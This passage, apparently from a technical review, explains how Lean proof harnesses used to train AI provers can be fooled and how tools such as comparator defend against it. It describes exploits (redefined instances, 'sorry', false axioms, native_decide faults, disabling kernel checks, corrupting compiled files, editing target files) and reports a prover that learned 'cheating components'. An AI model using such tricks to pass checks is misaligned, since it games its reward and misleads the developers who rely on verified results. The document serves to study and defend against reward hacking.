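The same problem occurs with program specifications, which are formal statements of what a program should do. The specification `ensures true` does not constrain the program's output, and `requires false` covers only situations that cannot occur. Both are trivial to verify, so they can outscore a serious specification that fails verification. *SpecRL* (2026) gives a reward of 0 to both, and to any submission that modifies the program. This blocks the most obvious vacuous specifications, but detecting nearly vacuous ones requires measuring how much a specification rules out. *SpecRL* does this by running tests, which have no equivalent for most mathematical theorems.

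Strict rewards can also leave a model with no training signal. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which also trains models to write specifications, no attempt passed every stage in 37% of the larger model's groups of attempts and 47% of the smaller model's, so an all-or-nothing reward would have given no signal on those groups. *AuXSpec* gives partial credit for completing some of the stages, which restores the signal in most of them. But partial credit would reward various shortcuts, and each one needed its own rule to block it.

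### Lean code that proves something else

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. On Xena, Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement" but not the headline result.

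OpenAI released the Lean code to accompany the papers and never claimed that it proved the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalizations were still incomplete. So this is not a case of deception or of a model exploiting a reward. But a reader who assumes that Lean has checked the main theorem of any paper with Lean code will be wrong about 13% of the time. A training pipeline that made the same assumption would reward a model for proving a theorem when Lean had checked only a corollary.

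Meta made a claim about faithfulness in spring 2026, when it announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues collect the objections that Lean users raised. Meta reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent said that in the algebraic geometry book, the system had proved exactly the results that mathlib already contained. These complaints concern individual books, and nobody has audited the whole collection. Meta tested the translations for faithfulness mainly by asking other AI systems.

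### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. It released a written proof and a Lean formalization. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the formalization does not faithfully translate the written proof, and give two detailed examples.

One example concerns a lemma about a function F and the solution of a differential equation that involves F. The written proof bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The Lean proof needs derivatives up to order m + 5, which makes its bound weaker. It needs the extra derivative because it uses an infinite sum whose terms shrink faster than those in the written proof. The other example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version includes an extra quantity and proves the bound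 with different inequalities.

Neither example casts doubt on the final theorem. A proof can use any lemmas strong enough to establish its conclusion, and the Lean check shows that the weaker lemmas suffice. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift…*, quotes Hansen as saying "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong". According to Reed, it is unresolved whether OpenAI will revise the Lean code or defend it.

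Bastounis and colleagues use a much simpler example to show why a Lean version can't replace refereeing of the written proof. They gave ChatGPT a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, but the proof used the wrong factors. When they asked for it in Lean, ChatGPT found the right factors and returned a valid proof, which left the original error undetected.

A separate argument concerns whether OpenAI proved the right theorem. The official prize problem allows a breakdown under a smooth external force, and OpenAI's theorem uses this option. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". As with Erdős Problem 124, comparing the Lean code with the official wording cannot settle which version of the problem mathematicians should care about.

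### What the halting-problem result rules out

Bastounis and colleagues base their comparison with the halting problem on a general theorem. A textbook might, for example, pick a polynomial p with integer coefficients and define N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set r = 1/(N + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. In their view, a faithful translator must translate the remark if N exists and refuse if it doesn't.

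No algorithm can always tell which case applies. For any computer program, there is a polynomial of this kind whose equation for n has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. N therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a machine that could determine whether any program halts on any single input could not always determine whether N exists, because there are infinitely many inputs to check. More elaborate definitions of N make the question harder without limit. In this sense, Bastounis and colleagues call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

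Trying translations until Lean accepts one does not avoid this problem. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. With the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. But a translation that uses Lean's function sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the remark. A system rewarded for a statement that compiles and has a proof would stop at this mistranslation.

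The general theorem matters much less for a fixed statement that an expert has read. It is a worst-case result about an infinite family of polynomials, and one line of algebra settles the case of x₁ + x₂ − n. The theorem also concerns a translator that must always reach a verdict, whereas a training pipeline can discard a problem when nobody is sure its definitions make sense, and lose only that problem.

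The definition of faithfulness is also open to question. A translator could write "if N is the smallest such number, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", which is provable whether or not N exists, or it could add the existence of N to the claim for the prover to establish. Both translations make the textbook's hidden assumption explicit and leave open whether it is true. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the textbook said neither of these things, but stating the assumption probably makes a better training problem than the original.

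### The same words with a different meaning

When the harness supplies the statement, it has to check that the submission proves that statement. The simplest way is to search the submitted file for the statement's text. In *A better Lean checker*, a discussion on the Lean forum, Jason Rute (2025) shows how a two-line file can defeat this check.

The symbol `+` has no single meaning in Lean. The elaborator looks for an instance, which is a registered entry that specifies what addition means for a given type. The first line of Rute's file registers a new instance for the natural numbers, and this one multiplies. The second line proves:

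```
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0
```

Lean uses the new instance, so the theorem is actually 1 × 0 = 0. According to Rute, the file compiles and passes lean4checker, and `#print axioms` shows nothing wrong. Even the commands that display the theorem show `1 + 0 = 0`, because Lean still prints the operation as `+`. The kernel correctly accepted a proof that 1 × 0 = 0, so this is not a soundness bug.

Comparing the fully elaborated statements exposes the change. With some details left out, they are:

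```
reference:   HAdd.hAdd (instHAdd instAddNat) 1 0 = 0
submission:  HAdd.hAdd (instHAdd instNatAdd) 1 0 = 0
```

`instAddNat` is Lean's own instance and `instNatAdd` is Rute's. The source text omits the instance, so the two statements are identical when compared as text. Elaboration adds it, so comparing the elaborated statements reveals the difference. This comparison also catches new notation, as well as a submission that changes what the `theorem` command does, which Rute mentions as another possibility. It must cover the contents of every definition the statement uses, not just the names, because a submission could give a familiar name to a different definition. The comparator tool works this way.

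*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that this weakness appeared during training. The harness checked that the target theorem was intact but let the prover edit everything around it. After 100 training steps, the prover's submissions passed the harness's checks on 999 of 1,024 training problems, but many contained what the paper calls "cheating components". The developers repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80. At step 96, the new model passed the original checks on only 702 problems, but a higher proportion of its proofs were valid.

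Their repair converts each proof into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the source code, and inspects it for cheating, which clearly helped. But a syntax tree describes the code before elaboration, so the inspection has to recognize each trick by its form. Comparing elaborated statements requires no list of tricks, because it checks only the theorem's final statement.

### When an exact comparison is too strict

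An honest submission may add definitions and lemmas. Rute worries that these could make Lean choose a different but equivalent instance, and an exact comparison would then reject a good proof. In the same discussion, Mario Carneiro suggests defining the target statement first and having the kernel check that the submitted proof proves it. The kernel would then accept a proof whose statement is definitionally equal to the target, meaning that the kernel can turn one into the other by unfolding definitions and computing.

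This still catches Rute's example, because the original statement computes to 1 = 0 and the altered one to 0 = 0. If the theorem were 2 + 2 = 4, the altered version would be 2 × 2 = 4, and the kernel would accept it. That is harmless, because both compute to 4 = 4 and the same proof works for both.

Carneiro's approach is awkward when the submission has to supply a definition as well as a proof. If a problem asks for all numbers with some property, and the prover must define `answer` and prove it correct, the prover could define `answer` as the set of all numbers with that property. The theorem then matches the template and has a one-line proof, but the definition doesn't show which numbers are in the set. Programming tasks have a similar problem. Niels Voss, another contributor, describes a function that provably returns a prime greater than n but loops forever when run. Such tasks need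 an additional rule about what counts as an acceptable answer.

### Proofs that two statements are equivalent

Two faithful translations of a theorem may use different definitions, and the kernel may be unable to turn one into the other by computation alone. A looser test requires a proof that each statement implies the other. Huang and colleagues suggest using such a test, called Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence (BEq), as a reward for translators.

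The test works well on the misstated Goldbach conjecture described earlier. The real conjecture easily implies the weakened version. But the weakened version is already a theorem, so deriving the real conjecture from it would mean proving Goldbach.

But the test can fail when both statements are provable. The faithful statement about odd primes and the vacuous one about a prime equal to 4 are both true, so a prover can prove each separately and conclude that they are equivalent without deriving either from the other. With no restriction on the proof, a strong prover could certify any provable statement as a translation of any provable theorem. BEq limits the tactics the proof may use, to keep it close to a direct transformation of one statement into the other. Tight limits reject some faithful translations, but loosening them lets more bad ones through.

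An equivalence test also needs a trusted formal statement. Benchmarks with human translations have one, but new papers, where automatic translation would be most useful, usually don't. If a trusted statement exists and the goal is to train a prover, one direction of the equivalence is enough. The harness can let the prover restate the problem in any form, as long as it proves both the restatement and that the restatement implies the original. Together these give the kernel a complete proof of the original, so a weakened restatement earns no reward unless the prover can still derive the original from it.

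## Placeholders, added axioms and compiled computation

A submission can prove the right statement and still depend on an unproved assumption. The kernel takes the environment as given, and a submission can add to it by filling a gap with a placeholder, declaring an axiom, or running a computation outside the kernel and asserting the result. In each case the kernel works correctly, and `#print axioms` should list the unproved part as an axiom.

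### The placeholder `sorry`

People who write Lean proofs by hand often put `sorry` in place of the parts they haven't finished, so that Lean can check the rest. The elaborator turns `sorry` into a use of an axiom, which Lean's documentation gives as:

```
sorryAx {α : Sort u} (synthetic := true) : α
```

Here α can be any type, and the axiom supplies an element of it. That element is an unspecified natural number if α is ℕ, and a proof of α if α is a proposition. The kernel therefore receives a proof term of the right type and accepts it, and the theorem enters the environment like any other. The `synthetic` label marks placeholders that Lean inserted itself. When a tactic fails, Lean prints an error and inserts one so that it can continue with the file.

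Lean prints a warning about `sorry`, but only for the declaration that contains it:

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry

theorem main_result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
```

Lean issues a warning for `helper` but not for `main_result`. If `helper` is in a separate file that Lean has already compiled, the file with `main_result` compiles without any message, and a search of its text for "sorry" finds nothing. According to the Lean Language Reference, the editor also shows double check marks beside a theorem whose dependencies are incomplete. The axiom report for `main_result` does list `sorryAx`, because it covers both direct and indirect dependencies.

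Even within one file, searching the text for `sorry` is a poor test. It misses `admit`, a tactic with the same effect, and rejects a valid proof with "sorry" in a comment. Lean's `sorry` warning is not fully reliable either, because a bug involving the `apply?` tactic suppressed it in some older versions.

### Benchmark statements as lemmas

Benchmark authors also use `sorry`, writing each problem as a theorem with `sorry` where the proof should go. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that this makes the statement available as if somebody had proved it, so a prover could cite the benchmark's theorem instead of proving it.

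Under some harnesses, a submission can cite the benchmark's own copy of the theorem, whose proof is only `sorry`. If the harness replaces the `sorry` with the submitted proof, there is no earlier theorem to cite. But if it imports the benchmark file and asks for the same statement under a new name, the kernel will accept a one-line citation. The axiom report would list `sorryAx`, so this shortcut earns a reward only when the harness does not check the report.

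Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use the command `proof_wanted` instead. They describe it as a Lean 4 keyword, but it comes from a library called Batteries, where it marks useful statements that still need a proof. According to an older version of the Batteries documentation, Lean checks that the statement is well formed and then discards it, so nobody can use it as an axiom. According to a newer version, the command leaves a private placeholder of type `ProofWanted T`, where T is the statement. The placeholder only records that somebody wants a proof of T. It is not an element of T, so the kernel will not accept it as a proof. Another wanted statement in the same file can refer to the placeholder in special brackets, but Lean then adds T to the new statement as a hypothesis. Both versions therefore support the main reason for the recommendation.

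The audit also claims that `proof_wanted` prevents the use of `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code, because Lean never constructs a proof term. This is true only until somebody attempts the problem, because the prover must then submit an ordinary theorem with a proof, and `proof_wanted` does not restrict the tactics in that proof.

Developers who use comparator also don't need to switch to `proof_wanted`. Comparator's challenge files need a `sorry` for each missing proof, but its axiom check would reject a submission that cited an unproved theorem.

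### Why one false axiom is enough

Once a file declares an axiom with the `axiom` command, citing the axiom's name counts as a complete proof of its statement, even if the statement is false.

Suppose a file contains an axiom that every natural number is less than 100. Then 100 < 100, which contradicts mathlib's theorem that no number is less than itself. The contradiction gives a proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. In Lean, as in ordinary logic, anything follows from `False`. To prove a statement P from it, one considers every way `False` could have been proved and derives P in each case. There are no such ways, so there are no cases to check, whatever P is. One false axiom in a shared file would therefore let a prover solve every problem that imports the file.

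A false axiom can look reasonable. Lean's documentation gives an example from programming language theory. In some languages, a function that works on lists of every type cannot look at the elements, so it can only rearrange, repeat or drop them. Applying such a function f to a list and then changing each element with another function g therefore gives the same result as applying g first and then f. This principle is useful elsewhere, but it would be a false axiom in Lean, because the law of excluded middle makes it possible to define a function f that returns the empty list when the elements are natural numbers and leaves all other lists alone. Take a list with one element that isn't a number, and let g turn that element into 42. Applying f first and then g gives the list [42], but applying g first and then f gives the empty list.

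Lean prints no warning when a file declares an axiom. In *Alias for sorry* (Dvořák, 2022), a discussion on the Lean forum, Kyle Miller contrasts this with the "noisy" `sorry` and reports knowing of no way to make new axioms cause warnings. A harness that looks only for errors and `sorry` warnings will therefore accept a proof that uses an added axiom. Searching the submission for the word "axiom" catches the obvious cases but misses axioms in imported files and any that a metaprogram adds without the keyword. The axiom report lists all of these by name if the theorem depends on them.

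### Axioms in benchmarks

Some problem files add an axiom for good reason. An author may want to set a problem that relies on a published theorem missing from Mathlib, and proving that theorem in Lean could take months, while declaring it as an axiom takes one line. Solutions then depend on the published theorem being correct, as mathematicians' proofs normally do. But a harness that permits only Lean's three standard axioms would reject every correct solution that uses the added axiom.

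The 199 axiom findings in the audit all come from ProverBench, which has 325 problems, 310 of them from textbooks and tutorials. One problem can contain several axioms, so the share of ProverBench problems with an axiom may be lower than 61%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count all 199 among their proven faults, but the presence of an axiom proves only that a prover could cite it, not that the axiom is false or makes the problem easier than the author intended.

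They recommend banning axioms from benchmark files altogether. An author who needs a published theorem can still define it as a proposition and make it a hypothesis:

```
theorem target (h : PublishedTheorem) : Consequence
```

A proof of `target` can use `h` just as it would have used the axiom, but the assumption is now visible in the statement. The harness can then allow only the three standard axioms without rejecting good solutions. If `PublishedTheorem` is misstated and false, `target` is vacuously true, but other problems are unaffected because the hypothesis applies only to this one.

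### Evaluation by the kernel and by compiled code

A computer can settle some statements by calculation, for example that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Lean's library contains procedures that determine whether such statements are true, and the tactic `decide` runs one of these procedures inside Lean's logic. The kernel unfolds the definitions and simplifies the resulting expression until it reaches `true`. This is slow, although the kernel has fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers.

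The tactic `native_decide` compiles the same procedure and runs it, which can be several orders of magnitude faster. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so the result is only as reliable as the compiler and the code that was run.

That code may differ from the definitions the kernel uses. The annotation `implemented_by` tells the compiler to run a different Lean function in place of the original, and `extern` does the same with code from another language. Library authors use both for speed, and neither requires a proof that the two versions agree. In *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025), another forum discussion, Voss asks how confident Mario Carneiro is that the replacements in Lean's core are consistent. "It's definitely not", Carneiro replies, and describes the compiler as "unsound by design".

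A submission can also attach its own replacements, so it can prove a false statement with `native_decide` without finding a bug in Lean. Henrik Böving, another contributor to the forum, considers the tactic perfectly fine as long as no third party can inject code into the computation, but in reinforcement learning the prover is a third party that can inject such code.

A text search for `native_decide` misses several other ways to run compiled code. In *Linter for native_decide* (Rothgang, 2025), Kyle Miller lists `decide +native` and a longer form that sets the same option. The tactic `bv_decide` sends problems about fixed-width binary numbers to an external solver, then uses compiled Lean code to check the certificate the solver returns. Rothgang had proposed a text-based check for mathlib, but several people in the discussion preferred to check the axioms.

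### From one general axiom to one per computation

Up to Lean 4.28, `native_decide` made the kernel call compiled code. As Miller describes it, the tactic defined a true-or-false value for the claim and then built a lemma using the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool`. To check the lemma, the kernel had Lean evaluate that value outside the logic. The axiom report listed `Lean.ofReduceBool` and, in later versions, `Lean.trustCompiler`, which is the trivial statement that `True` is true and existed so that it would appear in the report.

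These names were the same for every computation, so the report couldn't show what the compiled code had supposedly established. It was useful only for confirming that the general axiom was absent. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) objected that accepting this axiom meant trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler".

A third annotation, `csimp`, lets the compiler replace one function with another only if a theorem proves them equal, but that theorem can itself depend on a false axiom. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, showed that the axiom report for the final result then listed the general axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` but not the false one. A harness that permitted compiled computation would have accepted the proof.

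Since Lean 4.29, released in March 2026, the tactic runs the computation itself and, if the answer is `true`, adds an axiom that asserts this result (Breitner, *Heads up*, 2026). The kernel treats it like any other axiom. The axiom report lists a separate axiom for each computation, with names such as `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) calls this "One Axiom per Native Computation". A reader can look up each axiom to see exactly which result the proof assumes.

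The developers deprecated the old machinery at the same time and removed it several versions later, in Lean 4.35, according to the Lean Language Reference.

The change could easily break a harness that rejects proofs by searching the axiom report for forbidden names. After an upgrade to 4.29, the report for a `native_decide` proof contains neither `Lean.ofReduceBool` nor `Lean.trustCompiler`, so a harness that looks for those two names will start accepting compiled computations. A harness that accepts only the three standard axioms needs no update, because the new names are not on its list.

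### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described a fault in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function that cuts a piece out of a string. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition returned the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

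With "a truly marvelous proof" as the original string, the argument goes like this:

1. By ordinary evaluation, the piece is the empty string.
2. By `native_decide`, the same piece is "a truly marvelous proof".
3. The empty string therefore equals a string that isn't empty, which proves `False`.
4. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from `False`, as does every other statement.

Lean's editor showed the double check marks beside the theorem. The kernel made no mistake, because the conclusion does follow from the axiom that step 2 added. But there was no proof that the compiled function always returns the same result as its definition. The axiom report for the theorem, `flt`, lists the three standard axioms and `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which asserts the false result. A harness that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected this proof, even if nobody knew about the string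 fault.

The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the disagreement between the two versions of the function five days after it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists both fixes.

Similar faults had occurred before. *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, 2025) reported one in a function that combines the elements of an array. The function's definition and its faster replacement disagreed when the stopping point was past the end of the array, so when adding 1, 2 and 3, one gave 6 and the other gave 0. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) reported a fault in the compiler itself, which gave the value 1 to an expression that should have been 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Böving fixed it within five hours. Such quick repairs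 reassure people who use Lean honestly, but they help less in training, since a prover can exploit a fault for as long as its developers keep using the affected version.

### Whether to allow compiled computation

The main argument for allowing `native_decide` is that some calculations are too large for the kernel. Böving gives the example of solver certificates that run to hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes. The Lean Language Reference describes compiled computation as generally trustworthy inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide`, because they depend on fixed code that people have vetted. Kevin Buzzard compares `native_decide` to Python, which calculates accurately although nobody has formally verified it.

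AI provers already use `native_decide`. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, GasStationManager (2025) writes that most of these uses seem benign. They tend to be small calculations, such as checking the first few cases of a claim. But the tactic has known exploits, so GasStationManager proposes counting a use as verified if somebody finds a Lean proof of the same goal that doesn't use it. GasStationManager wrote an AI agent to search for such proofs, and it eventually replaced every use of `native_decide` in Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and in the few Kimina-Prover miniF2F proofs it was tried on.

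This is good evidence that small calculations rarely need compiled code. But the trial was small and didn't include the very large computations that concern Böving, who objects that a record of every step in one would be too large for the kernel to process. Some correct results would therefore never get a replacement proof.

Applied to training, the proposal would let the prover use `native_decide` to find out whether a claim is true, but reward only a proof without it. This takes extra computing time and leaves some true successes unrewarded. It is still probably the better choice, because allowing `native_decide` in rewarded proofs gives the prover an incentive to look for wrong results in compiled code. Mathlib doesn't allow the tactic at all, as Kim Morrison explains in the same discussion. Morrison wants the owners of AI provers to turn it off by default.

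### Lists of permitted axioms

The harness can catch `sorryAx`, added axioms and compiled computation by checking every axiom the submitted theorem depends on against a list of permitted axioms. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the harness rejects any submission that uses one of these devices, whatever the axiom's name and whichever file it comes from.

The right list of allowed axioms can depend on the checker. *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?* (Hanson, January 2026) concerns a fourth entry in the list for Nanoda, an independent kernel that rechecks mathlib every day. The entry was there because two definitions in Lean's core library mentioned the axiom, and it was harmless because Nanoda cannot run compiled code. Lean's own kernel could at the time, and another contributor showed that this let `Lean.ofReduceBool` be derived from `Lean.trustCompiler`.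 A harness that used Lean's kernel with the same list could therefore have accepted proofs that relied on compiled computation.

The program that collects the axioms can also be wrong. In *Checking axioms with leanchecker* (Wieser, 2025), Thomas Zhu pointed out that SafeVerify, which GasStationManager had said forbids non-standard axioms, relied on a Lean function that returned an empty list for a known example involving `sorry`. The same function also overlooked axioms that other axioms referred to, so it could omit `Lean.trustCompiler` from the report on a `native_decide` proof. Release notes in the Lean Language Reference record this second bug as fixed.

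Such errors lead to false acceptances, because an empty list contains nothing forbidden. An independent kernel is a useful second check because it works from an exported file that must contain every axiom the proof uses. If the export leaves one out, the proof term refers to a name that doesn't exist, and the kernel rejects it.

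## Faults in the software around the kernel

A list of permitted axioms helps only if the harness applies it to the right theorem, in an environment the submission has not tampered with. The harness is ordinary software that sends text to Lean, collects the reply and turns it into a reward. An error in any of these steps can reward a worthless submission even when the kernel makes no mistake, and in some of the cases below the theorem never reached the kernel.

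### Filters on the source text

Some harnesses inspect a submission before Lean runs. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) describes one from EPFL. It rejects a submission that is longer than 262,144 characters, declares no theorem, or imports anything other than the required files. It then masks comments and strings, so that harmless mentions there don't count, and searches the rest for `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom` and three keywords for unusual kinds of declaration.

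The filter does not block `native_decide`. It also allows `macro_rules` and `elab`, two commands that can change how Lean reads the text after them, and Milikic and colleagues acknowledge that accepting a proof then depends on trusting those constructs. A file can use these commands to give harmless-looking words a new meaning after the filter has finished. Banning them would probably exclude few honest proofs, since competition problems rarely call for new syntax. But a list of banned words will still miss any unsafe command its author doesn't know about.

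After the file compiles, the EPFL harness looks up the expected theorem and compares the statement Lean prints for it with the target. This catches a missing theorem and most altered ones. It would presumably miss the redefined `+` described earlier, because Lean prints the altered sum exactly like the real one.

### Reused Lean sessions

Starting Lean afresh for every proof wastes time reloading Mathlib. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source server, built for reinforcement learning, that keeps a pool of Lean processes running instead. It splits each submission into a header, which contains the imports, and a body, then sends the body to a process that has already loaded the same header. On a laptop, this cut the time for 100 proofs from 8 minutes 14 seconds to 5 minutes 50 seconds. A 60-core machine checked 1,000 proofs in under 4 minutes.

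A reused process has usually run other submissions' code. Restoring the environment saved after the imports removes the theorems those submissions declared, but a metaprogram can also change things outside the environment, such as files on disk or data elsewhere in the process. A harness has no easy way to check that the process is still as it was after loading the imports.

Rechecking accepted proofs in a new process avoids the problem. Harmonic's system, described in *Aristotle*, searches for proofs through long-running Lean sessions, then writes each finished proof to a self-contained file and runs Lean on that file from the beginning to look for kernel errors and check the axioms.

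The final run also guards against a session reporting that no goals remain when the assembled proof term is wrong. This can happen because these sessions can apply tactics one at a time, which suits a search, while the kernel can only check a finished proof. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion on the Lean forum, Auguste Poiroux mentions recently fixed bugs in this tactic-by-tactic mode that had let wrong proofs through.

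### Success inferred from missing messages

Kimina Lean Server returns Lean's errors and warnings for each submission, and somebody has to turn these into a verdict. In the same forum discussion, Marco Dos Santos posted the server's verdict on a proof that DeepSeek had published as complete:

```
{'has_error': False, 'is_valid_no_sorry': False, 'is_valid_with_sorry': True}
```

If Lean finds no error in a proof that contains the placeholder `sorry`, the proof counts as valid when `sorry` is allowed, but it fails the stricter test, `is_valid_no_sorry`. The stricter test is the natural one for a reward. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, used a test of this kind to guide a proof search, counting an attempt as a success if it compiled and the server found no `sorry`.

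The server's result for DeepSeek's proof was correct, but a test like this depends on Lean reporting the placeholder. Poiroux found that Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, gave no `sorry` warning for the tactic involved, `apply?`. Eric Wieser replied that a missing warning doesn't reliably show that a proof is complete, and asked why people weren't simply using lean4checker and an axiom check. Vamshi and Yang later ran the axiom report on every proof that had passed their test and found some that depended on `sorryAx`.

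The three values also describe the whole file, not a particular theorem. Unless the harness separately compares the proved statement with the assigned one, a file that proves something easier could get the same verdict as a solution. Even a theorem that appears in the source may be missing once Lean has finished. In *Understanding output of Lean web interface* (Grechuk, 2025), Yaël Dillies recalls a bug that made a declaration fail silently, so it never entered the environment and the editor showed nothing wrong. Dillies recommends looking up the theorem by name after the proof, which produces an error if the theorem doesn't exist.

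Grechuk had started that discussion after Aristotle worked for about 30 hours on a proof. Lean's web editor responded to the result with "No goals" and 36 messages, and Grechuk could not tell whether Lean had accepted the proof. Harness developers can easily misread Lean's output too. Axiom Math runs an online Lean service in which one tool sets a field called `okay` to true whenever the code compiles, even if it uses `sorry` or a forbidden axiom. According to the documentation, a field of the same name in another tool, *verify_proof*, is true only if the proof passes verification. A developer who bases the reward on the first tool's `okay` field will reward proofs that use `sorry`.

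A harness sometimes gets no reply from Lean because Lean crashed, the network failed or time ran out. Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* lists robust handling of all such problems among the strict requirements for the company's Lean service. A harness that looks only for error messages might count a crash as a success. It also needs to check that the environment contains a theorem with the right name and statement, and that the kernel has accepted its proof.

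### Code that runs during compilation

Evidence that a proof is valid can be false if the submission's own code produced it. Lean normally sends a finished declaration to the kernel before adding it to the environment, but low-level functions can skip this step, and a debugging option turns the kernel check off. The rest of Lean treats a theorem added this way like any other, and the axiom report may show nothing unusual, since a bogus proof term need not mention any axiom. Replaying the declarations through the kernel, as lean4checker does, supplies the missing check.

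*FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) describes how a prover might learn to skip the kernel. If a model is told that its proof passed the tactics but failed the kernel, it might disable the kernel check to make the proof pass. Rute worries that this might happen too rarely for anyone to notice.

A replay reads its declarations from a compiled `.olean` file. This file is close to a copy of Lean's memory, and Lean follows the pointers (references to memory locations) in it without checking that they are valid. Code that runs during compilation can write a malformed file, and a checker that loads it may misbehave. Henrik Böving, who developed comparator, gives the example of an attack that makes the checker print "accept" when it should reject.

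A submission can also edit files that a later check relies on. For example, if the target statement is on the same disk, the submission's code could replace it with an easier one while Lean compiles the proof. The check would then find that the proved statement matches the target. Preventing this requires a sandbox that limits where the code can write.

Running the submission in a separate process from the kernel also makes some kernel faults harder to exploit. Release notes in the Lean Language Reference describe soundness bugs that only a malicious metaprogram running in the kernel's own process could use, and others that checking the proof outside that process did not stop.

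### The manual's ladder of checks

The Lean Language Reference arranges its recommended checks in order of strictness. Each one catches everything that the checks before it do, and more.

| Check | What it adds | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor | Catches failed tactics, missing goals, `sorry` in this theorem and honest bugs in tactics | The imported files, including their axioms and unfinished proofs, and the meaning of the statement |
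| `#print axioms` | Catches `sorry` in earlier theorems, added axioms and compiled computation | The honesty of the imported files' authors and the meaning of the statement |
| lean4checker | Catches theorems added without a kernel check and bugs in how Lean manages the kernel's data | The format of the compiled files, the machine, and the way the submission interprets the statement |
| comparator | Catches altered statements and definitions, code that attacks the checker, and bugs that only some of the kernels share | The challenge file, the sandbox, comparator's own code, Lean's logic, and the absence of a bug common to all kernels |

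According to the manual, a command-line build that finishes without errors or warnings gives the same guarantees as the editor marks. Kimina Lean Server's success test therefore gives about the lowest level of assurance, and arguably a little less, because an editor mark at least belongs to a particular theorem. The manual recommends the lowest level for everyday work by people who trust the files they import. This level is a weak basis for rewarding unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which the manual classes as malicious.

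lean4checker has a setting that makes it useful for training. Run with `--fresh`, it replays everything, including the imported libraries. Without that option, the user can tell it to assume that certain files are correct, which is faster. A harness that supplies its own copy of Mathlib has good reason to trust that copy, as long as no submission can write to it.

### Inside comparator

The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built comparator to support a series of AI mathematics competitions. The user lists the names of the theorems to check and the axioms to permit. The tool's documentation, *Comparator*, describes six steps:

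1. Build the challenge file, which contains the trusted statements, in a sandbox.
2. Export the result to a format that other programs can read without loading the compiled file.
3. Build and export the solution in the same way. The sandbox lets the solution's code read the disk but write to almost nothing outside the project's build folder.
4. Check that each theorem has the same statement in both exports, including every definition the statement uses and every definition those use in turn.
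5. Check that the proofs use only permitted axioms.
6. Replay the solution's declarations in Lean's kernel, and in other kernels if the user has enabled them.

The submission's code can run only in step 3. It may corrupt the compiled file or take over the export program, but it can pass on only the exported text. Comparator accepts that text only if it contains a proof of the right theorem that satisfies steps 4 to 6. Corrupting the export is therefore useless unless the text exploits a bug in the parser, the comparison or every kernel in use. In October 2025 Böving put the core of the checker, without the protective measures, at 176 lines of code, short enough for a careful person to read in full.

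A solution could in principle alter a part of Lean's core library that the challenge doesn't mention. Böving thought this attack unlikely at the time and noted that a second kernel would deal with it. According to the current documentation, step 4 includes the core declarations that the kernel treats specially, even if the statement doesn't use them.

Comparator's sandbox, a program called landrun, is a more practical concern because it has a known vulnerability that requires a fix in Linux 7.1. The documentation recommends adding a further restriction for this reason. A developer who copies only the last part of the recommended command would omit that restriction and remain exposed to the vulnerability.

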